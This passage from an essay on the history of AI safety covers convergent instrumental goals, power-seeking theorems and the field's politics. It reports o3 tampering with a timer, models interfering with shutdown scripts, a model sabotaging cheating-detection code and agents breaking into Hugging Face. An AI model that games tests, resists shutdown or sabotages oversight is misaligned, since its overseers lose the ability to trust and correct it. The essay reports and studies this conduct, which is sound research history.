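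By 2025 researchers were finding the same thing in models that the public used. That June, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at a set of research-engineering tasks. In one task, the model was supposed to make a program run faster but tampered with the timer instead. On a broader set of tasks, where the model usually could not see how METR would score it, the rate was below 1%. When METR asked o3 ten times whether the user would have wanted this kind of behavior, it answered no every time.

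Those answers bear on the 2006 dispute. Hibbard was right that capable machines would be able to make distinctions that people find trivial. Current language models can tell a smiley face from a happy person. But o3 could tell what its users wanted and cheated anyway, so an AI can recognize an intention without acting on it, as Yudkowsky had maintained. His explanation of why an AI would go wrong still needs correcting, because he attributed much of the problem to the AI learning the wrong concept, while in METR's tests the problem was what training had rewarded.

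### From chess robots to shutdown tests

Stephen Omohundro, a former computer science professor, presented convergent instrumental goals to AI researchers in a ten-minute talk at the University of Memphis on 3 March 2008. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) is the transcript. He said that a carelessly designed chess robot would resist shutdown and break into other machines to copy itself, and he compared it to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

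His reasoning started from self-improvement. A system that can change its own software has a strong incentive to improve it, because it benefits from each improvement for the rest of its existence. It also needs to be clear about its goals, or a careless change might make a machine that loves books start burning them. It has reason to remove inconsistencies in its preferences too. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up fuel without ending up anywhere it prefers. A standard theorem in economics shows that, to avoid all such traps, an agent must act as though it is maximizing a single measure of value, called a utility function.

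The "drives" toward self-preservation and resources follow from there, as does a drive to keep the same goals, since a robot with different goals would not play chess. Omohundro allowed a few exceptions. In one, which he credited to Carl Shulman, an agent in a conflict might add a taste for revenge to its goals, because an enemy who knows about it will be less likely to attack.

The talk also gave an example of what people now call reward hacking. If the robot's goal is to maximize the number in the register that counts its wins, it can increase the number without playing.

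The idea met resistance even when a speaker with good academic credentials presented it. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled expecting listeners to start working out how to design safer systems, but some stood up, red in the face, to argue. He said his nine-year-old nephew had followed the logic easily. Resistance continued two years later, when a blogger who had found the paper through a *Vox* article published *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) on a Utrecht University website.

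*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) kept one of Omohundro's drives, self-preservation, and treated it as a problem with a possible solution, in which a robot leaves its off switch working because it is unsure what people want. The paper left out self-improvement, theft and copying, as well as Omohundro's claim that nearly every powerful system would develop such drives. But it credited Omohundro with identifying the incentive, and MIRI's work on corrigibility with a first step toward formalizing it.

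Turner and colleagues' *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) revived the broader claim. The paper analyzed what an agent would do if it pursued a randomly chosen goal as well as possible. In a simple example, an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to one final outcome, and the right path leads to a choice between two. If each outcome's value is drawn at random between 0 and 1, all three are equally likely to be the best, so going right is the better choice for two-thirds of all goals. The agent can also expect a higher value on the right, an average of 2/3 compared with 1/2 on the left, because it can pick the better of two outcomes.

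Alexander Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. Its general result covers choices where the options on one side include a copy of those on the other, as with shutdown. If being switched off leads to one outcome and staying on keeps nine others open, staying on is better for nine goals out of ten.

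Omohundro had reasoned from examples, while Turner and colleagues proved a theorem that mathematicians could check. But the theorem concerns perfect agents with random goals, and companies build imperfect agents whose goals they have tried to choose. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that the meaning of "power" has shifted. In Turner's sense, an agent gains power whenever it becomes better placed to achieve its goals, which agents unsurprisingly want. The original argument requires that an AI would find it useful to take enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Turner and colleagues suggest that an agent might have to seize everything to keep its options open, but they give little argument for this.

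Turner and colleagues acknowledged the idea's origins, citing Bostrom's book, the 2012 paper in which he named the orthogonality thesis, and an earlier MIRI workshop paper by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares that formalized the same idea. Turner's funders included the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Long-Term Future Fund, both close to the effective altruist and rationalist communities.

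*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes several later tests on language models. When Perez and colleagues gave models questionnaires, larger models expressed a stronger wish to keep their goals, and models with more training on human feedback were more inclined to avoid shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research tested behavior by giving models a simple task on a computer that was due to shut down before they could finish. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism despite instructions to leave it alone, in up to 97% of runs in some conditions.

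The logic resembles that of Omohundro's chess robot, since a model that is off can't finish its task, but the results depend heavily on wording. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an earlier version of the test in 2025, the resistance disappeared once they told the models that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing. Some of the models may have been unsure which of two instructions took priority. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* notes that a preference for staying on within a test does not demonstrate a motive. Its history of the subject begins with the off-switch game and leaves out Omohundro's earlier work.

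*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, brought the two ideas together. The researchers let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks of the kind they used to train Claude. They then asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, and in about 12% of attempts it tried to sabotage the code. Explicitly permitting the cheating during training largely prevented the wider misbehavior. Nobody would have expected this from the reasoning of Omohundro or Yudkowsky, who had both derived bad behavior from the pursuit of a goal. Here it seems to have spread by association, as though the model, in learning to cheat, had also learned to be the sort of character that cheats.

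### The reasons for concern change

While researchers were turning old ideas into experiments, others noticed that people concerned about AI no longer gave the same reasons. Two essays from 2019 listed the arguments people were making.

Richard Ngo, then a research engineer at DeepMind, published *Disentangling Arguments for the Importance of AI Safety* in January. He counted six:

- An AI that maximizes a goal would be dangerous, the classic argument of Yudkowsky and Bostrom.
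- Nobody knows how to put a chosen goal into an AI, even a good one.
- Systems built with existing methods may become powerful before anyone can align them.
- People are themselves unsafe, and might behave badly with the power or in the strange situations that AI creates.
- People may misuse AI, or make society more fragile by relying on it.
- AI will change the world a great deal, so it is worth trying to influence how.

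Ngo thought the quality of the arguments for a conclusion mattered more than their number, although having many arguments usually makes a conclusion more believable. He warned that if a field keeps its conclusion while the reasons for it change, its members may be looking for reasons to believe what they already believe.

In May Tom Sittler published *A Shift in Arguments for AI Risk*. He began with *Superintelligence* and identified three features of its argument: the danger came from misaligned goals, AI would improve in a sudden jump, and catastrophe was the likely result. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace had since dropped the assumption of a sudden jump. They argued that humans could gradually lose control of the future as misaligned systems took over more and more of the economy. Other writers had dropped misalignment too, and worried about misuse or about AI making war between great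 powers more likely. Sittler wanted people who prioritized AI to make clear which of these arguments motivated them.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, went further and asked whether the classic arguments had ever been strong. He set out his doubts in a 2018 talk and a long 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours. The classic arguments relied on AI arriving almost at once, before anyone could learn from weaker versions. He argued that if AI developed gradually, people would see small failures and correct them. He also doubted that engineers would perfect an AI's abilities first and worry about its goals later, because the two usually improve together. To build a good household robot, for example, engineers must find some way to teach it what good housekeeping is.

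Garfinkel also objected to arguments that count possible goals. Even if most conceivable goals would make a powerful AI dangerous, engineers do not choose goals at random. Most arrangements of aircraft parts can't fly, but that is very little evidence about the aircraft engineers build. The same objection applies to power-seeking theorems that average over random goals. Like the field as a whole, Garfinkel lost confidence in the original arguments but still thought the subject deserved more money and attention than it got.

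### Ngo and Wei Dai on what went wrong

Ngo later worked at OpenAI and became one of the strongest critics of the attempt to win over mainstream researchers. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (24 February 2026), he argued that machine learning (ML) researchers and alignment researchers had been using different basic concepts, and that he, Open Philanthropy and others had made a significant mistake by pushing alignment researchers to adopt those of ML.

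For instance, machine-learning researchers once saw little sense in the idea of giving an AI an instruction in plain language, because in their framework a programmer set an agent's goal with a reward function. "Situational awareness", a model's knowledge of what it is and of its situation, didn't fit either. Researchers accepted both ideas once language models made them impossible to ignore. Ngo concluded that the older concepts had described the future better, and that translating them early had taken a lot of work and sometimes confused the people doing it.

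Ngo gave "goal misgeneralization" as an example of a bad translation. Researchers use the term for a system that carries the wrong goal over from its training into new situations. The name implies that there was a correct way to generalize, and Ngo thinks the deeper problem is that "correct" isn't well defined here. Yudkowsky had made nearly the same point about smiles. Ngo also thought that MIRI's formal paper on convergent instrumental goals was not very useful.

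Ngo's own contribution to the effort was a paper restating the alignment problem in the language of deep learning. Reviewers at one conference liked it, but the chair rejected it as too speculative. Ngo now values the paper much less than he did. He conceded that mainstream researchers were good at making alignment researchers more precise, and that one translated idea, Owain Evans's "out-of-context reasoning", had probably led to interesting experiments.

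Later that year he broadened the complaint in a series of LessWrong posts, *What just happened?* In the first post, he described the early rationalist community as a place of unusual clarity. He wrote that Omohundro's paper was a straightforward analysis of an idea that fits in a sentence, but that no other community could reliably produce such work or build on it. He thought most alignment research had since stopped looking for deep principles and settled for improving existing systems. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a response on LessWrong, quotes his list of the field's current mistakes. One of them is trading clarity about politics for conformity, much as he thinks the field once did with machine learning.

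Ngo put much of the blame on Holden Karnofsky's regard for prestige. By his account, Karnofsky first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007 and took about eight years to act on them, partly because MIRI lacked impressive endorsements. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million, university groups almost $10 million and OpenAI $30 million. Daniel Dewey, who had moved from Bostrom's institute to Open Philanthropy, said MIRI's share was small partly because few AI researchers supported its kind of work, so the work would attract few newcomers. Ngo objected that this let people who did not yet take the danger seriously decide which research on it was worthwhile.

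The most popular reply came from Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had been writing about decision theory with Yudkowsky's circle since before LessWrong existed. Dai thought Ngo was giving too little weight to how bad people in general, including those at MIRI, are at strategy and philosophy. For about as long as Karnofsky had been mistaken, MIRI had planned to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team and perhaps one philosopher. Dai argued that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, it would have been funding that plan.

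Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai pointed to statements from about 2013 that MIRI had not clearly withdrawn, and to a former employee's account of attempts to recruit people for a serious push toward general AI. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't establish what MIRI would have done with more money. Ngo also answered that MIRI's plan "failed gracefully" because its first step was to understand intelligence, and when that step failed, nobody had built anything dangerous.

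Dai and Ngo could both be right. The early writers may have had good concepts and a bad plan. If so, the field lost some of the concepts by conforming to machine learning, but it also moved away from the plan. Ngo's preferred alternative is hard to assess because it has produced so little that applies to present systems. One early contributor to the mathematics wrote in the same discussion that the field was extremely enjoyable but didn't have much connection to the AIs that companies were building. Ngo now works in that field, and acknowledged that readers might suspect him of promoting his own work.

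### Who gets the credit, and what to call the field

Recent papers surveying the field give its founders a fair amount of credit. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) begins the field's history with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, then describes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as the paper that turned their philosophical worries into a technical agenda. Roytburg and Miller connect side effects to Bostrom's paperclip example and reward hacking to Yudkowsky.

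*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) starts with Russell and *Concrete Problems* and mentions Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter as the field's intellectual roots. It also reports criticism that ties to rationalism and effective altruism made the field too uniform in outlook and shut out other people. Critics of the old circle have much more reason to mention it than researchers writing a technical paper about shutdown. Three papers are too few to establish a pattern, but credit seems to depend on the kind of paper. Histories name the founders, while technical papers can start with the first result they build on, as is normal in any science.

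A hostile 2025 essay in Palladium, a political magazine, described people who fear extinction from AI as losing one name for their subject after another. They first called it "AI safety", but groups with other concerns, such as misinformation and biased algorithms, adopted the name to share in its authority. The original users moved to "AI alignment", and outsiders adopted that too. Yudkowsky then coined "AI notkilleveryoneism", which no other group would want, but it failed to catch on even among the people it was meant for. According to the essay, the only name the public understands is "AI doomers", which came from opponents.

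The terms did not replace one another in such a neat order. LessWrong readers were discussing "Center for AI Safety" as a name in 2012, MIRI was using "value alignment" by 2015, and *Concrete Problems* put "AI safety" in its title in 2016. The older name is also still in use, and a Center for AI Safety now campaigns about extinction. But Palladium is right that the terms have broadened. Roytburg and Miller use "alignment" for work on both safety and ethics, though they found that about 83% of collaborations in 6,442 papers from 12 conferences stayed within one group or the other. Safety researchers usually want a system to pursue the goal its designers intended, while ethics researchers ask whose goal it was.

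AI companies widened the word in another direction. *What just happened?* reports that OpenAI researchers who cared about safety worked on training language models with human feedback. One of them justified WebGPT, a model that could look things up online, partly by arguing that it would be more honest. These projects led to ChatGPT. The methods were commercially valuable. In OpenAI's own comparison, people preferred the answers of a small model trained with human feedback to those of a model with over 100 times as many parameters. Christiano, who helped develop the method, thinks it mattered much less to ChatGPT's success than this result suggests. Ngo writes that the safety researchers' work differed very little from what someone who simply wanted more capable AI would have done.

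Muehlhauser worried in 2014 that neutral wording would draw in researchers who didn't care about the original problem. The people in Ngo's account did care about it, but "alignment" had become broad enough to cover whatever made a model more useful, so they could improve products for years under that name.

### Were the old premises mistaken?

All this might have happened even if nobody had been embarrassed by LessWrong. Scientists drop premises that turn out to be wrong and ask different questions when the technology changes.

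There is good evidence for this in the case of the sudden jump. Sittler found that it had faded even from what advocates wrote for one another. If embarrassment had been their main reason for dropping it, they would have left it out only of papers for academics. Christiano argued for a slower takeoff in 2018 on his blog, where readers already knew Yudkowsky's version and many accepted it. Even Ngo, who regrets so much of what followed, writes in *What just happened?* that Christiano has turned out to be right about the speed of progress. Christiano also expected that developers could reach general AI without a fundamentally new idea about intelligence, and Ngo thinks that is proving right as well.

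Language models have weakened other old premises. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) reports that its author has become less pessimistic over the past five years, chiefly because of what these models are like, and explains why certain earlier concerns do not apply to them. It still guesses that only 10 to 20 percent of the work is done. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), from the blog Windows on Theory, finds that models have become better aligned by several measures as they have become more capable, though not fast enough to keep up with the higher stakes. A theory in which greater intelligence mainly makes a badly specified goal more dangerous would not have predicted that alignment would improve with capability.

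The timing fits less well in other cases. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* left out superintelligence in 2016, when there were no capable language models to learn from. Its stated reason was instead that such talk led to imprecise speculation. Nobody had refuted convergent instrumental goals by then either. They were hard to study because no system was capable enough to show them, and researchers returned to them once they had models that could tamper with a shutdown script.

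So the reasons differ by premise. People stopped relying on a sudden jump largely because they found better arguments against it. Research on reward hacking and shutdown grew because researchers could test these problems, and the plainer vocabulary made that easier. Distancing best explains why papers for academics didn't mention superintelligence, at least when their authors believed in it, and it may explain some of the missing citations.

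Even the idea of an intelligence explosion has returned. In the same series of posts, Ngo reports that many people in AI safety, including Christiano, now take seriously the possibility of an imminent "software-only singularity", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software without needing more chips. Ngo doesn't expect one.

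## Did the old associations go away?

The old associations resurfaced along with the old arguments. In 2024 two critics argued that the effort to build advanced AI and make it safe had its roots in transhumanism and eugenics. That same year, a large funder stopped supporting rationalist projects. By the fall of 2026, when AI risk had become a national issue in the United States, journalists and White House officials were asking which movement the people warning about it came from.

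Academics had mostly asked about the work itself. The reviewers who read MIRI's papers in 2016 wanted to know whether the mathematics was good, and they could find out by reading it. A journalist or politician who hears that AI may kill everyone usually cannot check the claim, so it is reasonable for them to ask who is making it and what those people want. A good technical paper does not settle those doubts. In September 2026 a writer for Talking Points Memo, a US political news site, admitted to lacking the knowledge to judge the dangers and to having become "increasingly stuck" on how many prominent people in AI were rationalists, effective altruists or longtermists. (Longtermists think that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.)

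### The TESCREAL argument

In a 2024 paper, AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, made the most ambitious case about the origins of AI safety. Their acronym, TESCREAL, stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (which is close to Extropianism), Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

*The TESCREAL Bundle* was written to explain why companies are trying to build AGI, according to the page about the paper from DAIR, Gebru's research institute. The paper argues that the goal rests on values inherited from twentieth-century British and American eugenics.

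*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) summarizes the evidence. The same thinkers and organizations turn up in several of the seven movements. According to Gebru and Torres, the movements also adopted the early eugenicists' ideas about IQ, and most of their members hope to create something more intelligent and rational than any human. Like many religions, the movements expect either paradise or apocalypse. Believers think a technology that could transform human existence could also end it, and that fear drives them to build it first.

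Much of this is right. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both came from the Extropians' mailing list, and Yudkowsky's 2000 plan treated building AI quickly as a way to prevent disaster. Muehlhauser's 2013 remark about attracting "higher-g thinkers" shows how naturally MIRI's leaders ranked people by general intelligence. The link to eugenics is weaker, because eugenicists wanted to control who had children, and neither admiring intelligence nor hoping to build an intelligent machine commits anyone to that.

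Gebru and Torres also accuse the movement of using the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. Advocates had adopted much of this language because it sounded more respectable than "Friendly AI" and "the Singularity". It reassured many computer scientists but made Gebru and Torres more suspicious.

One of Gebru and Torres's objections to AGI does not depend on the idea's origins. They argue that engineers can develop safety tests for a system with a defined task, but nobody has defined what AGI is for. Jaiswal (2025) puts this point first in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Gebru and Torres therefore urge researchers to work on defined tasks and give up on AGI. Their position is surprisingly close to that of MIRI, which also wants companies to stop pursuing AGI.

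### Does it matter where an idea came from?

An idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. For example, whether an AI would have reasons to resist being switched off does not depend on what the first people to say so thought about IQ.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan grants that the label is useful. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it will cost lives, but they share assumptions most people would find odd, such as that human minds are not special and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in voting and free speech.

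Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan also thinks the dispute is really about facts. Someone who expects AI to threaten humanity within 30 years will worry about it whether or not they have a theory about future generations. Longtermism might even make climate change more urgent. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change causes human extinction at one in a thousand, and Brennan thinks a longtermist who took that seriously should consider a temporary ban on airplanes. Longtermists don't campaign for one because they believe other dangers are larger.

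This is a good answer to anyone who says that AI must be safe because transhumanists fear it. Gebru and Torres don't make that claim, and Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. They ask who gets to decide which dangers count, and a movement's history can be relevant to that question even if its predictions are correct.

Brennan also lists practices that Torres holds against the movement, including advising people on how to talk to journalists, avoiding needless controversy and trying not to put people off. Brennan answers, correctly, that all social movements do this. But the list shows how distancing can look to someone who already distrusts the people doing it.

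In a November 2026 paper, Silva and Oduro applied the TESCREAL argument to a survey of AI research. They had a language model sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research rose from 0.5% of accepted papers to 6.4%, or from about 35 papers a year to nearly 1,300, and overtook research on AI ethics. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Citing Gebru and Torres, Silva and Oduro conclude that this gap reflects the field's intellectual roots.

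The method produced part of this result. The model had to put each paper in a single category. Its instructions defined safety as research on problems such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control. They defined ethics as research on harms such as discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial discrimination would almost automatically count as ethics. Silva acknowledges that the definitions are the study's main design decision. The figures show that two groups of researchers divide up the subject, as Roytburg and Miller also found, but they can't show that eugenics is the reason.

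Most of these papers appeared at ordinary machine-learning conferences, years after advocates had changed their vocabulary and venues. Critics still traced the whole field back to the Extropians.

### Bostrom's email of 1996

Torres also found the most embarrassing document from those years, according to The Editorial Board (2023). It was an email that Bostrom, then a student in London, sent to the Extropians' list in 1996 during a discussion of offensive ways of communicating. The Daily Beast's *Nick Bostrom, Oxford Philosopher, Admits Writing Racist N-Word Email* reported that he used a racial slur in it and wrote that he believed Black people were less intelligent than white people.

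Bostrom heard that somebody was searching the archive and published the email himself on 9 January 2023. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he called it disgusting, said it did not represent his views "then or now", and noted that he had apologized within 24 hours of sending it. He took no position on whether genes contribute to differences between groups in cognitive ability, saying this was outside his expertise. He rejected eugenics as people commonly understand the word, but favored letting parents make many of their own choices about genetic screening, including some meant to enhance a child rather than prevent disease.

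Bostrom's apology didn't end the matter, even among sympathizers. One effective altruist wrote in *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* that discussing it was incredibly stressful and that debates about race and IQ were exceptionally hard. That August, after an investigation, Oxford told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere.

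Bostrom's email has no bearing on whether a superintelligence would be dangerous, and one message that he disowned the next day is poor evidence about a movement. His remarks on screening are more relevant to the TESCREAL dispute, because they show that the two sides mean different things by "eugenics". Bostrom distinguishes parents' choices from the atrocities of the last century. His critics see more continuity between the two, and Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* mentions that some had already objected to his concern about "dysgenic pressures", the idea that a population's abilities could decline if less able people have more children.

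Bostrom wrote that it would probably have been best if everything on the list had been "buried and forgotten". His Oxford post and his book had lent respectability to the argument for AI risk, but anyone could still read the list's archive.

### A funder withdraws

In 2024 some of the movement's own supporters were keeping their distance. Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provided most of the money that Open Philanthropy gave away. That year Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grants. It said that having too many causes had "stretched us too thin" and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. The announcement did not name the sub-causes or mention rationalists.

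In the EA Forum discussion under *An update from Good Ventures*, readers soon worked out some of the areas the foundation would no longer fund: research on whether digital minds can suffer, the welfare of wild animals, and the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong through the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, reported that Lightcone could no longer get grants either. He called the policy a "blacklist" of a whole community and wanted the foundation to judge Lightcone by its effect on AI risk.

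Moskovitz himself replied at length. He first wrote that the projects hurt effective altruism's brand, and not just him and his wife. He later took back part of that comment because he thought everyone had misunderstood it. He then called "PR risk" too narrow a description. He wrote that energy, attention, capacity for stress and political influence were also limited, and that he felt responsible for what his money did. He did not want to wake up to find someone he loathed on a stage, "only to discover I paid for the platform".

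Moskovitz criticized how rationalists practiced "decoupling", which means judging a claim separately from the person who makes it and from that person's other opinions. He thought it had become a purity test that let in people with the most fringe views as long as they were right about one unpopular thing. Habryka replied that refusing to dismiss someone's argument is very different from welcoming that person into the community. Moskovitz said he no longer wanted to be responsible for the community, even if supporting it would do good on balance.

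In a 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy estimated that a unit of impact cost $46 through LessWrong, $88 through the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, and $223 through the Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum. LessWrong published these figures in its late 2024 fundraising appeal, *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*. They measure how useful the site had been to people Open Philanthropy already considered valuable, so they don't show that its ideas were correct. But they make it unlikely that the foundation stopped funding LessWrong because it was ineffective.

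LessWrong, with around $200,000 left in the bank, responded by asking its readers for about $3 million. It claimed that ideas from LessWrong had clearly influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. It was also more specific about the funding than Good Ventures had been. In a passage quoted in Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, it said that Open Philanthropy could not use Good Ventures' money for groups that did almost any "rationality community building", even as a small part of their work.

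Habryka predicted the policy would backfire, because strange ideas had attracted other large donors, including Jaan Tallinn. One commenter pointed out that most of the bad press in the previous year had been about work that Good Ventures still funded, such as AI safety. Moskovitz agreed that there would still be plenty of negative attention. In October 2025 Good Ventures became willing again to fund research on digital minds.

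In the fall of 2026, a White House memo accused effective altruists of preferring "shrimp over families", although the movement's largest donor had stopped funding work on shrimp two years earlier.

### Killings, a resignation and a White House memo

The worst publicity for the rationalists came from a splinter group. On 20 January 2025 a shootout in Vermont killed a US Border Patrol agent and one of two people in a car he had stopped. Both people in the car had links to the "Zizians", followers of a blogger known as Ziz, who had once gone to rationalist gatherings. New Humanist counted at least seven deaths connected with the group, which never had more than about a dozen members. Most of the cases were still unresolved.

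Rationalists encourage people to follow arguments to uncomfortable conclusions, and New Humanist asks how far this was to blame for the Zizian killings. A journalist close to the community described a "little alarm" that stops most people when logical steps lead to a monstrous conclusion, and some Zizians may have learned to ignore it. But they were also poor, isolated and living in close quarters, and other rationalists treated the same ideas as thought experiments. With so few people involved, we can infer very little from the killings about the thousands who read LessWrong, and nothing about whether AI is dangerous. Still, many newspaper readers must have first heard of the community because of them.

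Attention moved to AI itself in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Coxon had spent formative years in London's rationalist subculture. A writer at Talking Points Memo, who considered the popular versions of rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism a mix of absurd ideas, said it "gives me a lot of pause" that so many people who fear AI came from this world, but warned that the movements' absurdity would not make AI safe. A second essay on the site noted that members of the same circle were both building AI and warning against it, and called them the "REL nexus" for want of a better name.

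Coxon's background seems to have mattered little in Congress. Twenty-seven members publicly reposted the resignation thread. About four days later, Holly Elmore, the director of the campaign group PauseAI US, brought volunteers to meet congressional staff. She reported that the staff were suddenly eager for details, though she had an interest in reporting progress.

The Trump administration attacked effective altruism instead. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism", and Axios reported on a memo circulating in the White House. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) says the memo called the movement alarmist, globalist and cult-like. Trump and his allies saw the warnings about AI as an obstacle to economic growth and to staying ahead of China, so they would have had a motive to attack the advocates under any name.

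Effective altruism had once been the more respectable connection, with founders at Oxford and a record of giving to the global poor. By 2026 it was also associated with Sam Bankman-Fried, who was in prison for fraud after his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. The movement also had critics on the left. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* calls rationalism and longtermism its "sister philosophies" and argues that effective altruist reasoning gives the very rich a moral excuse for amassing power.

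The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, at first took the Defense Department's slogan for satire. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he defended the movement's record on poverty and added that Alan Turing had warned of superintelligent machines in the 1950s. Russell and colleagues had similarly cited I. J. Good for the danger instead of Yudkowsky. These earlier warnings don't explain why the people worried about AI in 2026 so often knew one another. *The Economist* thought that some American critics, who would rather speed AI up to stay ahead of China, were avoiding the argument. In an editorial reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*, it complained that they found it easier "to play the nerd than the ball", though it agreed with critics that effective altruists reach some odd conclusions.

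### A break inside the pause movement

Like Yudkowsky, Elmore wants to halt AI development, but she broke with him in the fall of 2026 on the podcast of Liron Shapira, a PauseAI volunteer. She first complained that he did things that alienated people and damaged the cause's reputation. She felt betrayed by a photograph he had posed for with another well-known rationalist, because it made her public work on AI safety harder.

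Elmore's second complaint was about the plans the Singularity Institute had played down. Yudkowsky had hoped a small team at MIRI would build the first safe superintelligence and use it for a "pivotal act", a single intervention drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. She called this a coup and said he had never asked himself whether it was acceptable to "usurp the entire world" without people's consent.

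Shapira answered that consent was already part of "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more. He also thought Yudkowsky would have involved more people as the work went on. Elmore saw no sign of that. Her point is hard to dismiss, because having an AI estimate what people would want is different from asking them. Shapira also worried that advocates were attacking one another when they should be united, and that Elmore was asking too much of the man who had laid the movement's foundations.

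In 2013, academics wanted MIRI to show that its research problems were relevant to AI. Elmore leads a campaign that claims to speak for ordinary citizens, so she has to care whether its best-known thinker respects their right to decide. Better mathematics or a more neutral name would not have answered her objection.

### Did it help to be open?

In the fall of 2026, The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, investigated organizations that had helped put AI risk on the political agenda that summer. The investigation is the clearest example of what can happen to quieter groups. METR and Redwood Research had written a 91-page report on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and Encode AI had supported an open letter from 1,300 employees of AI companies. The reporters traced the leaders' connections through their donors, old jobs, EA Forum accounts and even former partners. They concluded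 that effective altruists had manipulated the Hugging Face incident to win support for a slowdown.

Most of their evidence doesn't show this. People who have posted on a public forum under their own names since 2014 aren't hiding much, and a shared donor doesn't make a technical report wrong. The paper did find signs that the launch of Coxon's resignation was planned. *The Wall Street Journal* published its interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared on an account less than a week old. Planned publicity is normal for a resignation meant to attract attention, and it is no evidence either way about whether the fear was sincere. But METR and Redwood are known for testing AI systems, not for belonging to a movement, so ordinary facts about their staff could seem like discoveries.

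People who leave the movement don't necessarily escape the association with it. Dario Amodei now distances himself from effective altruism. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, an AFP report published by Khaleej Times in November 2026, still called him a key figure in the movement's early days and noted that his sister is married to Holden Karnofsky. In 2013, Amodei and Karnofsky had told Yudkowsky in person that MIRI's strategy was bad. To an outsider in 2026, all three could look like members of one network.

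MIRI, by contrast, had already made public what a reporter might have uncovered. It had put its transhumanist hopes in its official strategy, and its leaders published a book whose title stated their conclusion. In February 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in Berkeley, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Being open did not prevent Elmore's criticism, though, and LessWrong, the most openly rationalist organization, had lost the backing of the field's largest donor.

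These groups also do different jobs. MIRI and PauseAI try to persuade the public, while METR needs AI companies and governments to trust its measurements, and it might lose that trust if it seemed more partisan. So the comparison can't show that METR would have done better by advertising its staff's connections.

Distancing seems to have affected different audiences differently. Neutral language and university authors probably softened the reaction of researchers, and may have helped Congress see Coxon as an AI researcher first. Reticence made things worse among people who already suspected a hidden agenda. Transformer blames years of closed-door meetings for an "aura of opacity" that led to distrust on all sides, and quotes Richard Ngo as saying that outsiders can't easily tell stated motives from an attempt to gain power. But it also reports that the commentator Anton Leicht considers the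 field's credibility with experts one of its best assets and fears that a badly run popular movement would damage it.

Effective altruism's leaders chose to be more open. Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand them, and that the scrutiny was a chance to explain them better. He said the movement was growing again, and pointed to attendance at its New York conference that October.
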